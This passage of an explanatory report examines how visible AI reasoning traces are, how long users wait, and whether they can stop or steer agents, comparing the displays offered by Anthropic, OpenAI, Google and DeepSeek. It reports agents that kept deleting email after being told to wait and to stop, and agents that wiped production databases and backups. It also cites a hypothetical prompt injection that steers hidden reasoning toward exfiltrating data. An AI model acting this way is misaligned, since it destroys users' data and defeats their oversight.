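# Latency, hidden deliberation and the user's ability to interrupt an AI system

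## Why long deliberation makes an AI system harder to supervise

A large language model generates text in small pieces called tokens, each conditioned on all the text before it. In English, a token is about three-quarters of a word, according to the rule of thumb in OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. The first consumer chatbots generated only the answer, which began to appear almost at once. Developers train reasoning models to write out intermediate working, sometimes a great deal of it, before answering. The full text of that working is called the reasoning trace, or raw chain of thought.

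Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) note in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* that longer reasoning often goes with higher accuracy in mathematics and programming, but also with higher costs and longer waits. Someone who gives the system a hard task may wait several minutes while it misreads the request or follows a bad idea to the end. If the system can also take actions, such as running code or sending email, it may do damage in that time. The person's ability to intervene depends on what appears on the screen, which controls the product offers, and how fast they can read.

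### From question to trace to answer

Wu and colleagues write the basic process as $M(q) \mapsto (r, a)$. Given a query $q$, the model $M$ produces a trace of $T$ tokens, $r = (r_1, \dots, r_T)$, and then an answer $a$. The model finishes the trace before it starts the answer, and it generates the answer with the trace in its context. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, part of the developer documentation for its Claude models, a model typically uses the trace to restate the question, try approaches, check intermediate results and drop the ones that fail. An error in the answer may therefore come from a step thousands of tokens earlier.

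An agent is an AI system that uses tools to act. The model writes a request to use a tool, such as a command to edit a file, and the software around the model carries out the request and returns the result. The model then continues, and it can reason further between tool calls. A turn runs from the user's message to the point where the system stops and returns control to the user. Anthropic counts the whole loop as one turn, however many tool calls it contains. Because the agent acts during the turn, someone who waits for the final message will be checking actions the agent has already taken.

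Most products stream their output, sending text to the user piece by piece as the model generates it. This lets the user start reading sooner, though the model runs no faster. While the model reasons, the provider may stream the reasoning trace itself, a summary (usually written by a second model), or nothing until the answer begins.

### The first word and the finished result

"Latency" can refer to different waits, several of which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis defines in its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*. Time to first token runs until the first token of any kind arrives, which is a reasoning token if the model returns its reasoning. Time to first answer token includes all of the initial reasoning. End-to-end time runs until the last token. When a provider streams its model's reasoning, the first delay can be very short and the second very long.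 Users can read the reasoning while they wait for the answer, but they see nothing during that time if the provider hides it.

The gap depends heavily on how much effort the user or developer requests. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026 and since superseded, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives a time to first answer token of about 200 seconds at maximum effort, 37 seconds at high, 6 seconds at medium (the default) and 3 seconds at low. Silences of several minutes therefore come with the most demanding settings, which people presumably choose when the work matters most, and are not normal for someone asking a chatbot a question. Whole tasks took much longer. On Artificial Analysis' benchmark, the model averaged 19.2 minutes per task at maximum effort and 6.6 minutes at medium.

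Some of an agent's delay isn't reasoning at all. *Demystifying Delays in Reasoning* divides up the time that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and a research agent from the software company LangChain spent on research questions, and finds that web search often accounted for most of the wait. Showing a user the full trace does nothing to fill those stretches. (Artificial Analysis leaves the running time of tools out of its end-to-end figure, so the wait in front of a working agent can be longer than that figure suggests.)

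### Five things a supervisor may want to do

People often talk about human oversight as though it were one capacity that a system either allows or doesn't. A person supervising a system at work may want to do at least five things:

- Observe the work as it happens, through the trace, a summary, or progress updates (short messages between an agent's actions about what it has found or will do next).
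- Stop the work. A hard stop ends the reasoning at once, with or without a demand for an immediate answer.
- Redirect it, by adding or changing instructions while the work continues. The usual word for this is steering.
- Correct the result, by rejecting, editing or sending back what the system hands over.
- Undo an action, by putting files, accounts or anything else the agent touched back as they were.

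A product can let users interrupt an AI system without showing them any of its reasoning. Anthropic, for example, lets developers set the display of Claude's reasoning to "omitted", in which case the application receives an empty field instead of a summary. The developer can still provide a working stop button, but until the answer begins, the user has only the elapsed time to help them decide whether to press it. A long wait could mean that the problem is hard or that the reasoning has gone wrong.

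In February 2026, Summer Yue could watch an AI agent delete email but could not stop it from a phone. Yue, whom Krebs on Security (2026) identifies as director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had asked an AI assistant called OpenClaw to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The assistant started deleting anyway. Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's account with a description of the screenshot, in which the agent's commands scroll past in a messaging app while Yue asks what is going on, tells it not to do that, and then twice orders it to stop, all within about three minutes. The agent continued, and Yue had to run to the computer hosting it. According to Yue, the inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, a step that condenses an agent's earlier conversation to save space, and the instruction to wait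 was lost.

Stopping and redirecting come apart too. Wu and colleagues describe an interruption as a cut at some fraction $X$ of the trace, after which the model receives the query, the partial trace $r_{:X}$ and some inserted text $i$:

$$M(q, r_{:X}, i) \mapsto (r', a')$$

In a hard stop, the remaining reasoning $r'$ is empty and the model has to answer from what it has. If $i$ is a request to hurry up or new information about the problem, the model continues reasoning from where it was interrupted. A hard stop therefore requires little more than a way to cut off the reasoning, while steering requires a product that accepts text mid-trace and a model that can use it. When Wu and colleagues ran their experiments, the programming interfaces of closed commercial models did not accept such input, so they ran their main tests on models with downloadable weights. They describe the standard method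 as aborting the process, editing the request by hand and starting over, which loses the partial work.

### How much of a trace can a person read?

Even if a product shows everything, whether the user can follow it depends partly on how quickly the model generates text and how quickly the user reads. As an example, assume a trace of 20,000 tokens, a model that generates 100 tokens a second, 0.75 words per token, and a user who reads 240 words a minute. That reading speed is close to the average for English non-fiction, 238 words a minute, which Brysbaert (2024) calculated in *How many words do we read per minute?* from 190 studies with 18,573 participants. The other figures are invented round numbers.

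A model that generates 100 tokens per second finishes a 20,000-token trace in 200 seconds. The trace contains 15,000 words, which take 62.5 minutes to read at 240 words per minute. When the answer appears, a reader who started reading when the model started writing has read 800 words, or about 5% of the trace.

The model writes 4,500 words a minute and the person reads 240, so the person will have read about one-nineteenth of the trace when it ends, whatever its length. A longer trace leaves more text unread. For the person to keep up, the model would have to slow down to between five and six tokens a second.

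Changing the assumptions moves the result less than one might hope. Brysbaert puts most adults between 175 and 300 words a minute for non-fiction, and cites an older estimate by the reading researcher Ronald Carver of 650 words a minute for scanning, where a person hunts for particular words and doesn't try to follow the text. The share of the trace covered by the time the model finishes is then:

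| Reading rate (words a minute) | Model at 50 tokens a second | Model at 100 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| 175 | 7.8% | 3.9% |
| 240 | 10.7% | 5.3% |
| 300 | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| 650 (scanning) | 28.9% | 14.4% |

A supervisor would probably be slower than these numbers imply, because the rates come from people reading ordinary prose, and a supervisor has to judge whether each step is right, often in mathematics or code. Carver's figure for reading to learn was only 200 words a minute.

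But someone reading in order sees the *first* 5%, which may be more useful than its size suggests. If a model begins by restating the question, the user can notice a misunderstood request within a few hundred words, early enough to stop the model and avoid most of the wait. Someone reading from the top will not reach a mistake halfway through the trace. The user could also jump to the newest lines, but would then lack the context needed to understand them.

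A 300-word summary takes 75 seconds to read at the same speed. If it arrives while the model is still working, the user can finish it with two minutes to spare. But the summary is one-fiftieth the length of the text it replaces, and the user doesn't choose what it leaves out.

### Wrong answers and wrong actions

When a user only asks a question, being an hour behind the model's reasoning need not be serious. The user can check the answer against another source, read the trace, or discard the answer. A bad answer wastes the time spent waiting, and it can do further harm if the user believes it. Accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong is called overreliance. Users can guard against it after the model has finished, without having watched the reasoning live.

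By then, an agent's mistake may already have taken effect. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* describes an incident at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. According to its founder, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers depended on, in a single call to its cloud provider. The call also deleted the backups, and a 30-hour outage followed. Our reader covers 36 words in nine seconds, but even a much faster reader would have had trouble preventing the damage, because there was no point partway through the call at which to interrupt it. The agent's later messages, however frank, couldn't undo the deletion.

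*'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports a September 2026 case in which an agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. A person could react in that time if they were watching and had a working control, but they could read only about 400 words. Press reports like this one focus on disasters, so they don't show how often agents make such mistakes, though they do show how little time a person can have to intervene.

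The ability to undo an agent's actions may sometimes matter more than the ability to watch them. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) describes how an agent from the coding company Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. Replit responded by improving its rollback system, which returns a project to an earlier state, and starting work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. Neither measure relies on a user spotting the problem during a run.

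### Three positions

Even with unlimited reading time, a supervisor can be misled by a reasoning trace that isn't faithful. Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reflects what actually produced the answer. When a faithful trace leads to a wrong answer, a careful reader has a chance of finding the error. But a trace can also lay out a tidy derivation when the answer really came from somewhere else, such as a hint in the user's question, and the reader is then checking reasoning that didn't produce the answer.

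One response is to show users the full reasoning. Few people will read 15,000 words, but some will look at the opening or search for the part they care about. Users can also return to the full text when something seems off, without relying on someone else's choice of what they need to see. The value of this depends largely on whether reading the reasoning helps people catch more mistakes or only makes them more confident in whatever the model concluded.

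Providers have mostly summarized the reasoning or hidden it. A summary is short enough for a person to read in the time available, and Anthropic says that summarizing also prevents misuse. But the user has to trust the provider's choice of what to include. If the reasoning is hidden, the user can judge the system only by its answers and actions.

The third position has a person step in at chosen points, such as before an agent deletes anything or spends money, instead of relying mainly on continuous watching. The tool loop suits this because the model cannot continue past a tool call until the surrounding software returns a result, and that software can hold the call until someone approves it. Yue had asked for much the same thing, but only in the conversation, where compaction could erase it. A check in the software still works if the model loses the instruction, but it depends on someone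 having chosen the right points to ask for approval and on the approver reading each request.

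## What users see while a model reasons

Someone deciding partway through a run whether to stop it has only what the product has displayed so far. Current products use four displays, sometimes in combination:

- Raw trace, streamed live. The provider sends the reasoning trace word for word as the model generates it.
- Summary, streamed live. A second model condenses the trace while the first is still writing it, and the user sees only the condensed text.
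- Progress updates. The reasoning stays out of sight, but the agent writes a short message to the user between actions.
- Hidden reasoning. No text arrives until the answer starts, though the product may show a clock or a spinning icon.

Users rarely choose among these options. A provider decides what its programming interface, or API, can return to other companies' software, and the developer who builds on the API decides what to request and what to show. In its own chat app, the provider makes both decisions.

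### One run on four displays

This example reuses the earlier figures of 20,000 tokens at 100 tokens a second and a reader who manages 240 words a minute. The task comes from Anthropic's documentation, where an agent has to find and fix the cause of a login test failure that appears after an hour of uptime. In this invented timetable, which assumes the tools take no time, the model reasons for 120 seconds and then opens a file, edits it at 160 seconds, reruns the test at 180 and begins its answer at 200. Putting most of the reasoning first is realistic. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, the first request after new user input typically carries most of the reasoning when Claude works with tools.

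Suppose also that the reasoning goes wrong five seconds in. The fault is in the login code, but the model treats the test as out of date and plans to rewrite it. How soon could a user find out?

With a raw trace, text appears almost at once and continues at 75 words a second, so the text in a 300-word window is completely replaced every four seconds. The mistaken step is about 375 words into the trace. Someone who reads from the top reaches it after 94 seconds, when the trace is already some 7,000 words long. Someone scanning at 650 words a minute would reach it after 35 seconds but might miss it. Either reader has time to stop the agent before the edit.

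If the summary has 300 words, split into five passages of 60 that each cover the previous 40 seconds, the first passage appears at 40 seconds and the user finishes reading it by 55. If it mentions the plan to rewrite the test, the user learns of the mistake 39 seconds sooner than the person reading the full trace. If the summarizing model leaves the plan out, the user's next chance to learn of the mistake is the second passage, at 80 seconds.

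A user who gets only progress updates sees nothing for two minutes. Just before opening the file, the agent sends a sentence or two, perhaps saying that the test looks outdated and that it will check what the test expects. The user then has 40 seconds to interrupt before the edit. The next update comes with the edit, so unless the software waits for approval, the user will probably still be reading the update when the file changes.

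With hidden reasoning, the user might watch a clock for 200 seconds and learn of the mistake from the answer. But the application still receives every tool call in full. If the product displays those calls, the user sees the agent open the test file at 120 seconds and change it at 160, with no explanation.

The amount of text differs enormously (the table assumes updates of 20 words each):

| Time since the request | Raw trace | Summary | Progress updates | Hidden reasoning |
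|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 4,500 words | 60 words | none | none |
| 120 seconds | 9,000 words | 180 words | 20 words | none |
| 160 seconds | 12,000 words | 240 words | 40 words | none |
| 200 seconds | 15,000 words | 300 words | 60 words | none |

If the user had asked a question that required no tools, the model would have taken no actions for progress updates to introduce. A product that relies on those updates would then have looked the same as one that hides the reasoning completely.

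### Anthropic's three settings

Developers who use Claude through Anthropic's API control all this with a field called "display", which takes three values:

- "summarized" returns a readable summary of the reasoning. Older models, up to and including Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, use it unless the developer chooses otherwise.
- "omitted" leaves the summary out. It is the default on Opus 4.7 and later Opus models, Sonnet 5 and 5.5, Haiku 5.5, and all the Fable and Mythos models.
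- "updates", which is still in beta, leaves the reasoning empty but returns the progress updates as text.

None of the three returns the raw trace. The summary is written by a different model from the one the developer requested, and the reasoning model never receives it, so it can't correct a misleading summary. Asking Claude to repeat its reasoning in the answer isn't a reliable way to get the trace. On recent models, including Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, the API may refuse such a request and label the refusal "reasoning_extraction".

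Each block of reasoning reaches the developer's computer with a "signature", an encrypted copy of the full text. When the agent has used a tool, the application sends the block back with the result, and Anthropic's server decrypts the signature so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning. The developer can store and return the signature but cannot read it. They also cannot fix a bad step by hand, because the blocks have to go back unchanged and the server ignores any text added to an empty reasoning field. To correct Claude's reasoning, a person has to give it a new instruction.

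The model writes at most one progress update before each tool call, and it can skip any of them. The user sees a summary of a longer note, usually a sentence or two, and a pause of several seconds before it appears is normal. Even a short update can still be useful. One example in Anthropic's documentation begins "Confirmed the retry path never refreshes the expired token" and then names the file the agent is about to edit. Under "summarized", though, the application receives updates and reasoning summaries in the same form and cannot tell them apart.

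Progress updates also become rarer in the runs where a supervisor might want them most. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* warns developers that this model writes fewer updates than its predecessor, especially at higher effort and in longer chains of tool calls, and that users "see the agent go quiet for minutes at a time". Sometimes the final message covers only the last step. The developer's settings and instructions can contribute to the silence. The updates arrive empty under the default setting, and instructions written for more talkative models, such as one to hold all findings for the final response, suppress them further. Anthropic suggests removing such instructions and, if that isn't enough, asking for brief updates and a closing recap. The guide also says that if a product collapses or hides tool output, the model may run a command to "show" the user something that never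 appears on the screen.

### Why omission is faster but costs the same

Anthropic says the main benefit of "omitted" is that the first words of the answer arrive sooner. The model doesn't reason any less, but delivery is faster because a streamed response arrives in order and the answer can't start until the reasoning block closes. Under "summarized", the server sends the summary in that block, so any delay in producing or sending the end of the summary also delays the answer. Under "omitted", the server skips the summary, sends the encrypted copy of the reasoning and starts on the answer.

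In the 200-second run, the model would still generate tokens for 200 seconds. Anthropic doesn't publish how much time skipping the summary saves, but it describes the delay from summarizing as minimal, so the saving is presumably small compared with a wait of several minutes. The first answer token arrives slightly sooner, but the user loses what they could have read while waiting and may wait minutes instead of seconds to see any text. A developer who wants a substantially shorter wait has to lower the effort setting.

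The price stays the same because Anthropic charges for the tokens the model generates, whether or not the developer receives them. A developer who requests summaries pays for the 20,000 reasoning tokens but not for the summary. With "omitted", they pay for the same 20,000 tokens and receive no reasoning text. OpenAI also bills hidden reasoning as output, and Google charges for the full reasoning even though its API returns only a summary.

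Unseen reasoning can make up most of the bill. In a sample usage record in OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, 1,024 of 1,186 output tokens are reasoning, about 86%. If our agent's answer were 400 tokens long, the share would be 98%. Customers can see the count, but without the trace they can't judge whether the reasoning was worth paying for. The count is also little use for tracking progress because, according to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, the breakdown of a streamed response appears only in the final usage event, when it is too late to interrupt.

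Developers using either company's models can set a maximum number of output tokens in advance, and reasoning counts toward it. If the 20,000 tokens had gone into a plain question and the developer had set a maximum of 15,000, generation would have stopped at 150 seconds, before the answer began. OpenAI warns that a customer can pay for a response with no visible output, and recommends leaving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when starting out. The limit stops the work without anyone watching, but it cuts off reasoning that was about to succeed as well as reasoning that has gone wrong.

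### What the other providers show

OpenAI's API doesn't expose raw reasoning. According to its documentation, which covers GPT-6.2 Astra, the API provides a summary only if the developer requests one, and some organizations may first have to verify their identity. The level of detail varies by model. In OpenAI's example, a developer asks for the capital of France and gets a six-word answer with a summary of more than 70 words. A summary can therefore take much longer to read than the answer when the question is easy.

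OpenAI's API also returns reasoning in encrypted form, for use in later requests, when a developer doesn't store responses on OpenAI's servers. Developers can ask the model for a short progress update, called a preamble, before it reasons further. OpenAI recommends labeling intermediate messages "commentary" to keep them apart from the final answer. A preamble can reveal within the first few seconds that the model misread the request, but it can't report later mistakes because the model writes it before most of the reasoning.

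Google's API for the Gemini 2.5 and 3 series also returns summaries only on request. If the developer streams the response, the summaries arrive in installments during generation. Otherwise a single summary comes with the finished response, too late to help anyone interrupt. Google recommends that developers read the summaries when a result is unexpected and use them to correct the next attempt. *Gemini 생각*, Google's Korean-language guide to its newer Interactions API, describes reasoning steps that always include an encrypted signature and may include a summary. The summary can be empty even when the developer wants one, for instance if the model did little reasoning.

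DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), shows much more of its models' reasoning. According to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, which covers its V4 models, the API returns the chain of thought in a separate field from the answer and can stream it live. Reasoning is on by default. An agent built on DeepSeek's API has to send the reasoning back in later requests, as one built on Claude's does, but DeepSeek's reasoning is ordinary text that the developer can read. In DeepSeek's weather example, the agent reasons that it needs tomorrow's date and tells the user in a separate message that it will look up the date first. A user could therefore see both the raw reasoning and progress updates.

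When people run open-weight models on their own computers, the operator decides whether users see the reasoning. These models write their reasoning as plain text and mark where it ends and the answer begins. *Reasoning Parser*, part of the documentation for the model-serving program LightLLM, covers the formats of DeepSeek's models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. Qwen3 puts a marker on each side of the reasoning, while gpt-oss writes to labeled channels for analysis, commentary and the final answer. OpenAI leaves raw reasoning readable in the models people can download, though it withholds it in its hosted models. According to the LightLLM documentation, the operator can also turn off streaming of the reasoning or merge it into the answer. A website built on an open model might show its visitors no reasoning.

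Chat apps may not follow the API defaults. Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings* describes a "Thinking" indicator with a timer in the Claude app and an expandable section above the response that contains a summary of the reasoning. The app offers this summary even for models whose API default is "omitted", but users who don't expand the section see little more than the timer. Occasionally the summary stops early with a message that the rest is unavailable, because Anthropic's safety systems have flagged something in the reasoning.

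What ChatGPT displays depends on whether the user selected the reasoning model or was switched to it automatically. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, from mid-2026, says that anyone who selects the Thinking option will see a "Thinking trace", even when the reasoning is brief. This is presumably a summary, since OpenAI doesn't release raw reasoning through its API. If the faster Instant option switches to Thinking automatically, the trace may not appear when the reasoning is brief. The model may also open with a preamble about what it plans to do, and the user can add instructions while it works.

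Since October 7, 2026, GPT-6 has been able to begin answering while it continues to reason or use tools, and then add more findings without another prompt, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. Unlike the four displays, this gives the user part of an answer to judge while the work is still going on. The feature belongs to a new response format that is not available at the Pro level, which is meant for difficult tasks and longer runs, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. Pro users got something closer to progress updates on October 16, when OpenAI announced that several agents could now work on parts of a task in parallel, with their progress visible in the conversation, and that users could open completed tasks to see what each agent had done.

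In the table, "API" means what a developer's software receives, which the developer may or may not pass on to users:

| Product | What appears by default | What else is available |
|---|---|---|
| Claude API, current models | No reasoning text | Summary, or progress updates alone |
| OpenAI API | No reasoning text | Summary |
| Gemini API, 2.5 and 3 series | No reasoning text | Summary, in installments if streamed |
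| DeepSeek API, V4 | Raw trace | Reasoning can be switched off |
| Open-weight models on one's own servers | Depends on the operator | Raw trace |
| Claude chat app | Timer | Summary, on a click |
| ChatGPT, GPT-5.5 Thinking | "Thinking trace", sometimes a preamble | None listed |
| ChatGPT, GPT-6 below Pro | May begin answering while still reasoning | None listed |

Google's and DeepSeek's chat apps may show something different from their APIs.

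### From o1 to hidden by default

OpenAI released the first widely used reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on September 12, 2024. According to *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* (Willison, 2024), ChatGPT showed a summary of the model's steps, which could be fairly specific. In one crossword example, the summary reported that the first letters of two entries didn't match and gave a replacement word the model was considering. The API showed no reasoning, although it billed for the hidden tokens. It also didn't support streaming, so a developer could wait several minutes and then receive the whole answer at once.

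DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with open weights and visible reasoning traces. In its documentation for the hosted version, deepseek-reasoner, DeepSeek told customers that they could view the chain of thought, display it, and distill it (use it to train other models). Four months earlier, OpenAI had withheld its model's chain of thought from developers.

On February 24, 2025, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and made its reasoning visible "in raw form" (Anthropic, *Claude's extended thinking*, 2025). The company called this a research preview and warned that the text would sound more detached than Claude's usual answers and would include wrong and half-baked ideas. In rare cases where the reasoning contained potentially harmful material, Anthropic encrypted that part and showed a message that the rest of the reasoning was not available.

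Anthropic began showing users summaries of the model's reasoning with Claude 4, in May 2025, though at first only for long traces. The forum discussion *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3* quotes the system card, the report Anthropic published with the models. A smaller model condensed the longer traces, about 5% of the total, and users saw the rest in full. A typical user might hardly have noticed, but someone waiting several minutes through unusually long reasoning was much more likely to get a summary.

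Anthropic's current documentation describes all the reasoning text its API returns as a summary, although the first few lines are more detailed on Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models. Mythos Preview summarized from the first token. From Opus 4.7 on, the API returns no reasoning text unless the developer requests it. The "updates" setting, whose beta label is dated August 2026, lets developers show what an agent is doing without showing how it reasons. Anthropic's API went from returning raw traces to returning empty fields by default in under two years, while OpenAI's moved slightly the other way, from no reasoning text to summaries on request.

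## The case for showing users the reasoning

Anthropic's API now returns empty reasoning fields by default, but in February 2025 the company released Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a raw reasoning trace and gave three reasons for showing it. The first was trust, because users who can watch the model reason can understand and check its answers more easily, and might get better ones. The second was alignment, because researchers had already used contradictions between a model's reasoning and its answers to look for deception. The third was interest, because the traces were often fascinating. Some of Anthropic's researchers with backgrounds in mathematics and physics thought Claude's way of exploring and double-checking was eerily like their own. The same post also listed drawbacks.

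These reasons apply even if users see the reasoning only after the run has ended, when they can still check an answer, study the trace for deception or simply enjoy reading it. The argument that people need to see the reasoning during the run, in time to stop the model, comes mostly from users, particularly programmers who supervise coding agents.

### Seeing a mistake in time to stop it

Put together from their posts, the argument goes roughly like this:

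1. People can correct only what they can see going wrong. This is close to a truism, though a mistake may also be visible in the agent's actions.
2. The first sign of trouble is often a false assumption in the reasoning. This is an empirical claim about how often agents go wrong in this way and how early the trace shows it.
3. Catching the assumption early saves time and prevents bad actions. This is also empirical, since it depends on how fast the person reacts and whether the model accepts the correction.
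4. So hiding the trace removes the chance to step in.

The conclusion needs two more empirical premises, which people usually leave unstated: that users read the trace while the model is working, and that nothing else on the screen would have warned them as soon.

*Thinking details interruption*, an undated post on OpenAI's forum, describes the sort of case this argument concerns. A user was rewriting a white paper with ChatGPT Pro when "the model made a bad assumption" two minutes in, and the user watched the process slowly go wrong. The user asks for a way to delete a false assumption, or to pause the model and correct it, which would save computing as well as time. But this user could already see the mistake, presumably in a summary, and lacked only a way to redirect the model, which ChatGPT has since added for some models.

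In *Not being able to see what the agent is doing*, abdoomalik, a user of the code editor Cursor, wrote that the agent started from wrong assumptions in "almost 5 of 10 requests", then chose the wrong tools, changed the wrong files and built more code on top. The result could look correct, and by the time it appeared the damage might be spread across several files. abdoomalik used to watch the reasoning, stop the agent early and supply the missing context, but now felt reduced to coding blind. A Cursor staff member replied that the agent still streamed its reasoning and users could still interrupt it, but the detail was now behind a click. abdoomalik, who had believed the reasoning was gone because it was collapsed by default, changed a setting and was satisfied.

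*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), which analyzes 20,574 real sessions, is more systematic than the "5 of 10" figure, which is one person's impression. A language model read each session as a whole and identified breakdowns that became visible when the developer later corrected the agent or pushed back. Vaughan (2026), a blog post about the study, puts misread intent at 26.95%, presumably of those breakdowns. In one example, an agent built a page that kept loading more items as the user scrolled, but the developer wanted buttons for moving between pages.

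Misread instructions are a common complaint, and developers often discover them from something the agent has already done. The count leaves out mistakes that no developer noticed. It also doesn't show how often the misreading appeared in the agent's reasoning before it started work, which matters most to the argument for visible traces. In the scrolling example it probably did, because an agent planning that page would have had little reason to leave the design out of its reasoning.

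Some developers say they catch errors by reading the model's reasoning. One contributor to *Thinking cycles cannot be expanded?*, another Cursor discussion, reported often interrupting the model to correct errors "mid-thought". Another contributor worried about agents deleting work that had not been saved to the project's history, and saw the reasoning as the only way to learn what a model was trying to do.

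Some users mostly read the reasoning after the model has made a mistake. In April 2026, Boris Cherny, who works on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, explained on Hacker News (as bcherny) that the product had started hiding reasoning by default, partly because most people don't look at it. A user called Wowfunhappy objected: "If Claude is thinking in the wrong direction I will stop it". When another user challenged this, Wowfunhappy added that in most cases the reasoning was useful after Claude had gone off track, for working out what to change before rolling back and trying again.

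The challenge came from andersa, who had often seen Claude write confused nonsense in its reasoning and then do the right thing anyway. Someone who interrupts at the first strange sentence will sometimes stop a run that was about to succeed, which can waste time too. mabl's *When the agent writes the right answer and chooses against it* (2026) covers the reverse case. In it, a developer who reads traces to tell whether an agent's odd move is principled or broken describes an agent that reached the right conclusion in its trace and then didn't follow it. A brief investigation had turned into the main task, and a supervisor who read only the trace would have approved.

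Users can delegate some of the reading to a program. In the same Hacker News thread, gck1 described running a helper program beside each unsupervised agent. If Claude's reasoning contains the word "pragmatic", the program interrupts and tells it to make the correct fix instead. It does the same for "pre-existing issue", a phrase Claude uses to deny responsibility for a failing test, though another user pointed out that some of those issues really had been there before. Such a program can easily keep up with 100 tokens a second, but it needs text to search, so it can't work if the reasoning is hidden.

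People can still find occasions to step in when they can't see the reasoning, so "removes the chance to step in" is too strong for them. In an earlier thread, steinnes told bcherny that seeing which files Claude was reading had often shown when to interrupt and add context, "saving thousands of tokens". That display showed Claude's actions but none of its reasoning. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) presents an analysis that Claude wrote from one developer's Claude Code logs. The developer's interruptions rose from 0.9 to 11.4 per 1,000 tool calls between late January and the end of March, while the reasoning went from fully visible to fully hidden. By the developer's account, the agent's work got much worse over the same weeks, and they were also running more agents at once, so hiding the reasoning may not have caused the rise. But the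 developer still found many occasions to stop an agent whose reasoning they couldn't see.

Hiding the reasoning trace can delay the user's chance to step in, often until after the agent has acted. This delay matters most when the user can't undo the action.

### Finding the fault in a prompt

Willison objected to hidden reasoning on the day OpenAI released o1. Developers who build software on a language model write prompts that the software will use repeatedly, and when a complex prompt gives a bad result, they want to know how the model interpreted it. Willison wrote that having key details of this hidden "feels like a big step backwards". His objection has little to do with users' ability to interrupt the model.

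Google's customers made the same complaint at length in May 2025, when the company replaced Gemini's raw traces with summaries in AI Studio, its website for developers. One reply to Ji_LingXuan, in *Massive Regression*, explains how developers use the traces for debugging. The model breaks the request into goals near the start of its reasoning, so a developer can spot a misunderstanding within a paragraph, rewrite the prompt to correct it, and run it again. With only the answer, they would have to guess which part of the prompt caused the trouble.

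Users sometimes discover their own mistakes by reading the trace. In the April 2026 thread, AquinasCoder often noticed a missing instruction while reading Claude's reasoning. Several Gemini users valued the raw text because it was blunter than the answer. It might include a statement that the user was wrong, followed by a decision to stay polite, and users complained that the summaries filtered this out.

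Google staff accepted much of the criticism in *Massive Regression*, agreeing that the summaries lacked the depth people needed to debug prompts and check Gemini's assumptions. In another reply in the thread, a product lead, whom TechIssuesToday identifies as Logan Kilpatrick, could imagine raw reasoning becoming "a critical requirement of all AI systems" as models do more during their reasoning. More than a year later, Google's API still returns only summaries.

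Reading speed is much less of a problem for debugging than for live supervision, because the model has already finished and the developer doesn't have to keep up with it. A developer might spend an hour on the trace of one test run if the prompt is going to run ten thousand times. The trace only has to contain a usable clue, and gck1 had yet to find a failure where it contained no hint of the cause.

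Security is another argument for showing the reasoning. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output*, a June 2026 Hacker News discussion, irthomasthomas refused to use or recommend models with hidden reasoning. In the commenter's hypothetical example, an attacker could plant instructions that redirect the reasoning toward a secret objective, perhaps sending data out through a tool call, while the summary and the answer look innocent. Displaying every tool call would expose some of these attacks, though the user might not understand why the agent made the call.

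### Paying for reasoning and keeping a record of it

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) object in *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* that customers pay for operations they cannot "observe, verify, or contest". Across four of OpenAI's reasoning models, the researchers measured 25 to 46 reasoning tokens for every answer token, so customers could not see at least 96% of the output they were billed for.

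*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) cites a single run of o3 on the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark that used 111 million tokens and cost $66,772. Hidden reasoning made up more than 60% of that cost. If the provider had misreported the hidden tokens by 30%, the bill would have been wrong by more than $12,000.

Sun and colleagues warn that providers' incentives could lead them to overcharge. A provider could report more tokens than the model generated, or it could encourage the model to pad its reasoning. Customers can't easily detect either. When the researchers trained small neural networks to predict the length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the estimates came within 25% of the true figure less than 30% of the time. A visible trace would let a customer check the count, but the researchers point out that padding would still be possible. They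 assume that commercial providers won't disclose everything and call for independent ways to verify the bill.

benvanik's complaint was about getting *too little* reasoning. The analysis estimated the amount from the length of the encrypted signatures, which tracked the length of the visible text closely (a correlation of 0.97) in the 7,146 blocks where both were available. By this estimate, reasoning had already fallen by about two-thirds in late February 2026, before Claude Code began hiding it. Cherny replied that hiding the text didn't affect how much the model reasoned, and pointed to a February change that let the model decide how long to reason. Anthropic later described a further change in March, which lowered the default effort, as "the wrong tradeoff" and reversed it. Here a plain token count would have settled much of the dispute, and benvanik asked for one. On the whole, the billing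 argument seems to support accurate counts and outside audits more than it supports showing everyone the trace.

A record of an agent's work can't fully explain its decisions without the reasoning behind them. McCanna, in *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, looked for the agent's reasoning in session logs and found a 600-character signature with no text. Developers can log an agent's inputs, outputs and actions but not its reasoning, and McCanna thinks people should know this "before you promise anyone an audit trail". Text displayed live may not be saved either. A user of Antigravity, Google's coding tool, reported in *Agent replies/thinking/reasoning in IDE missing* that some messages were visible only while the agent worked, then disappeared from the history and the exported chat.

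### What outside researchers need

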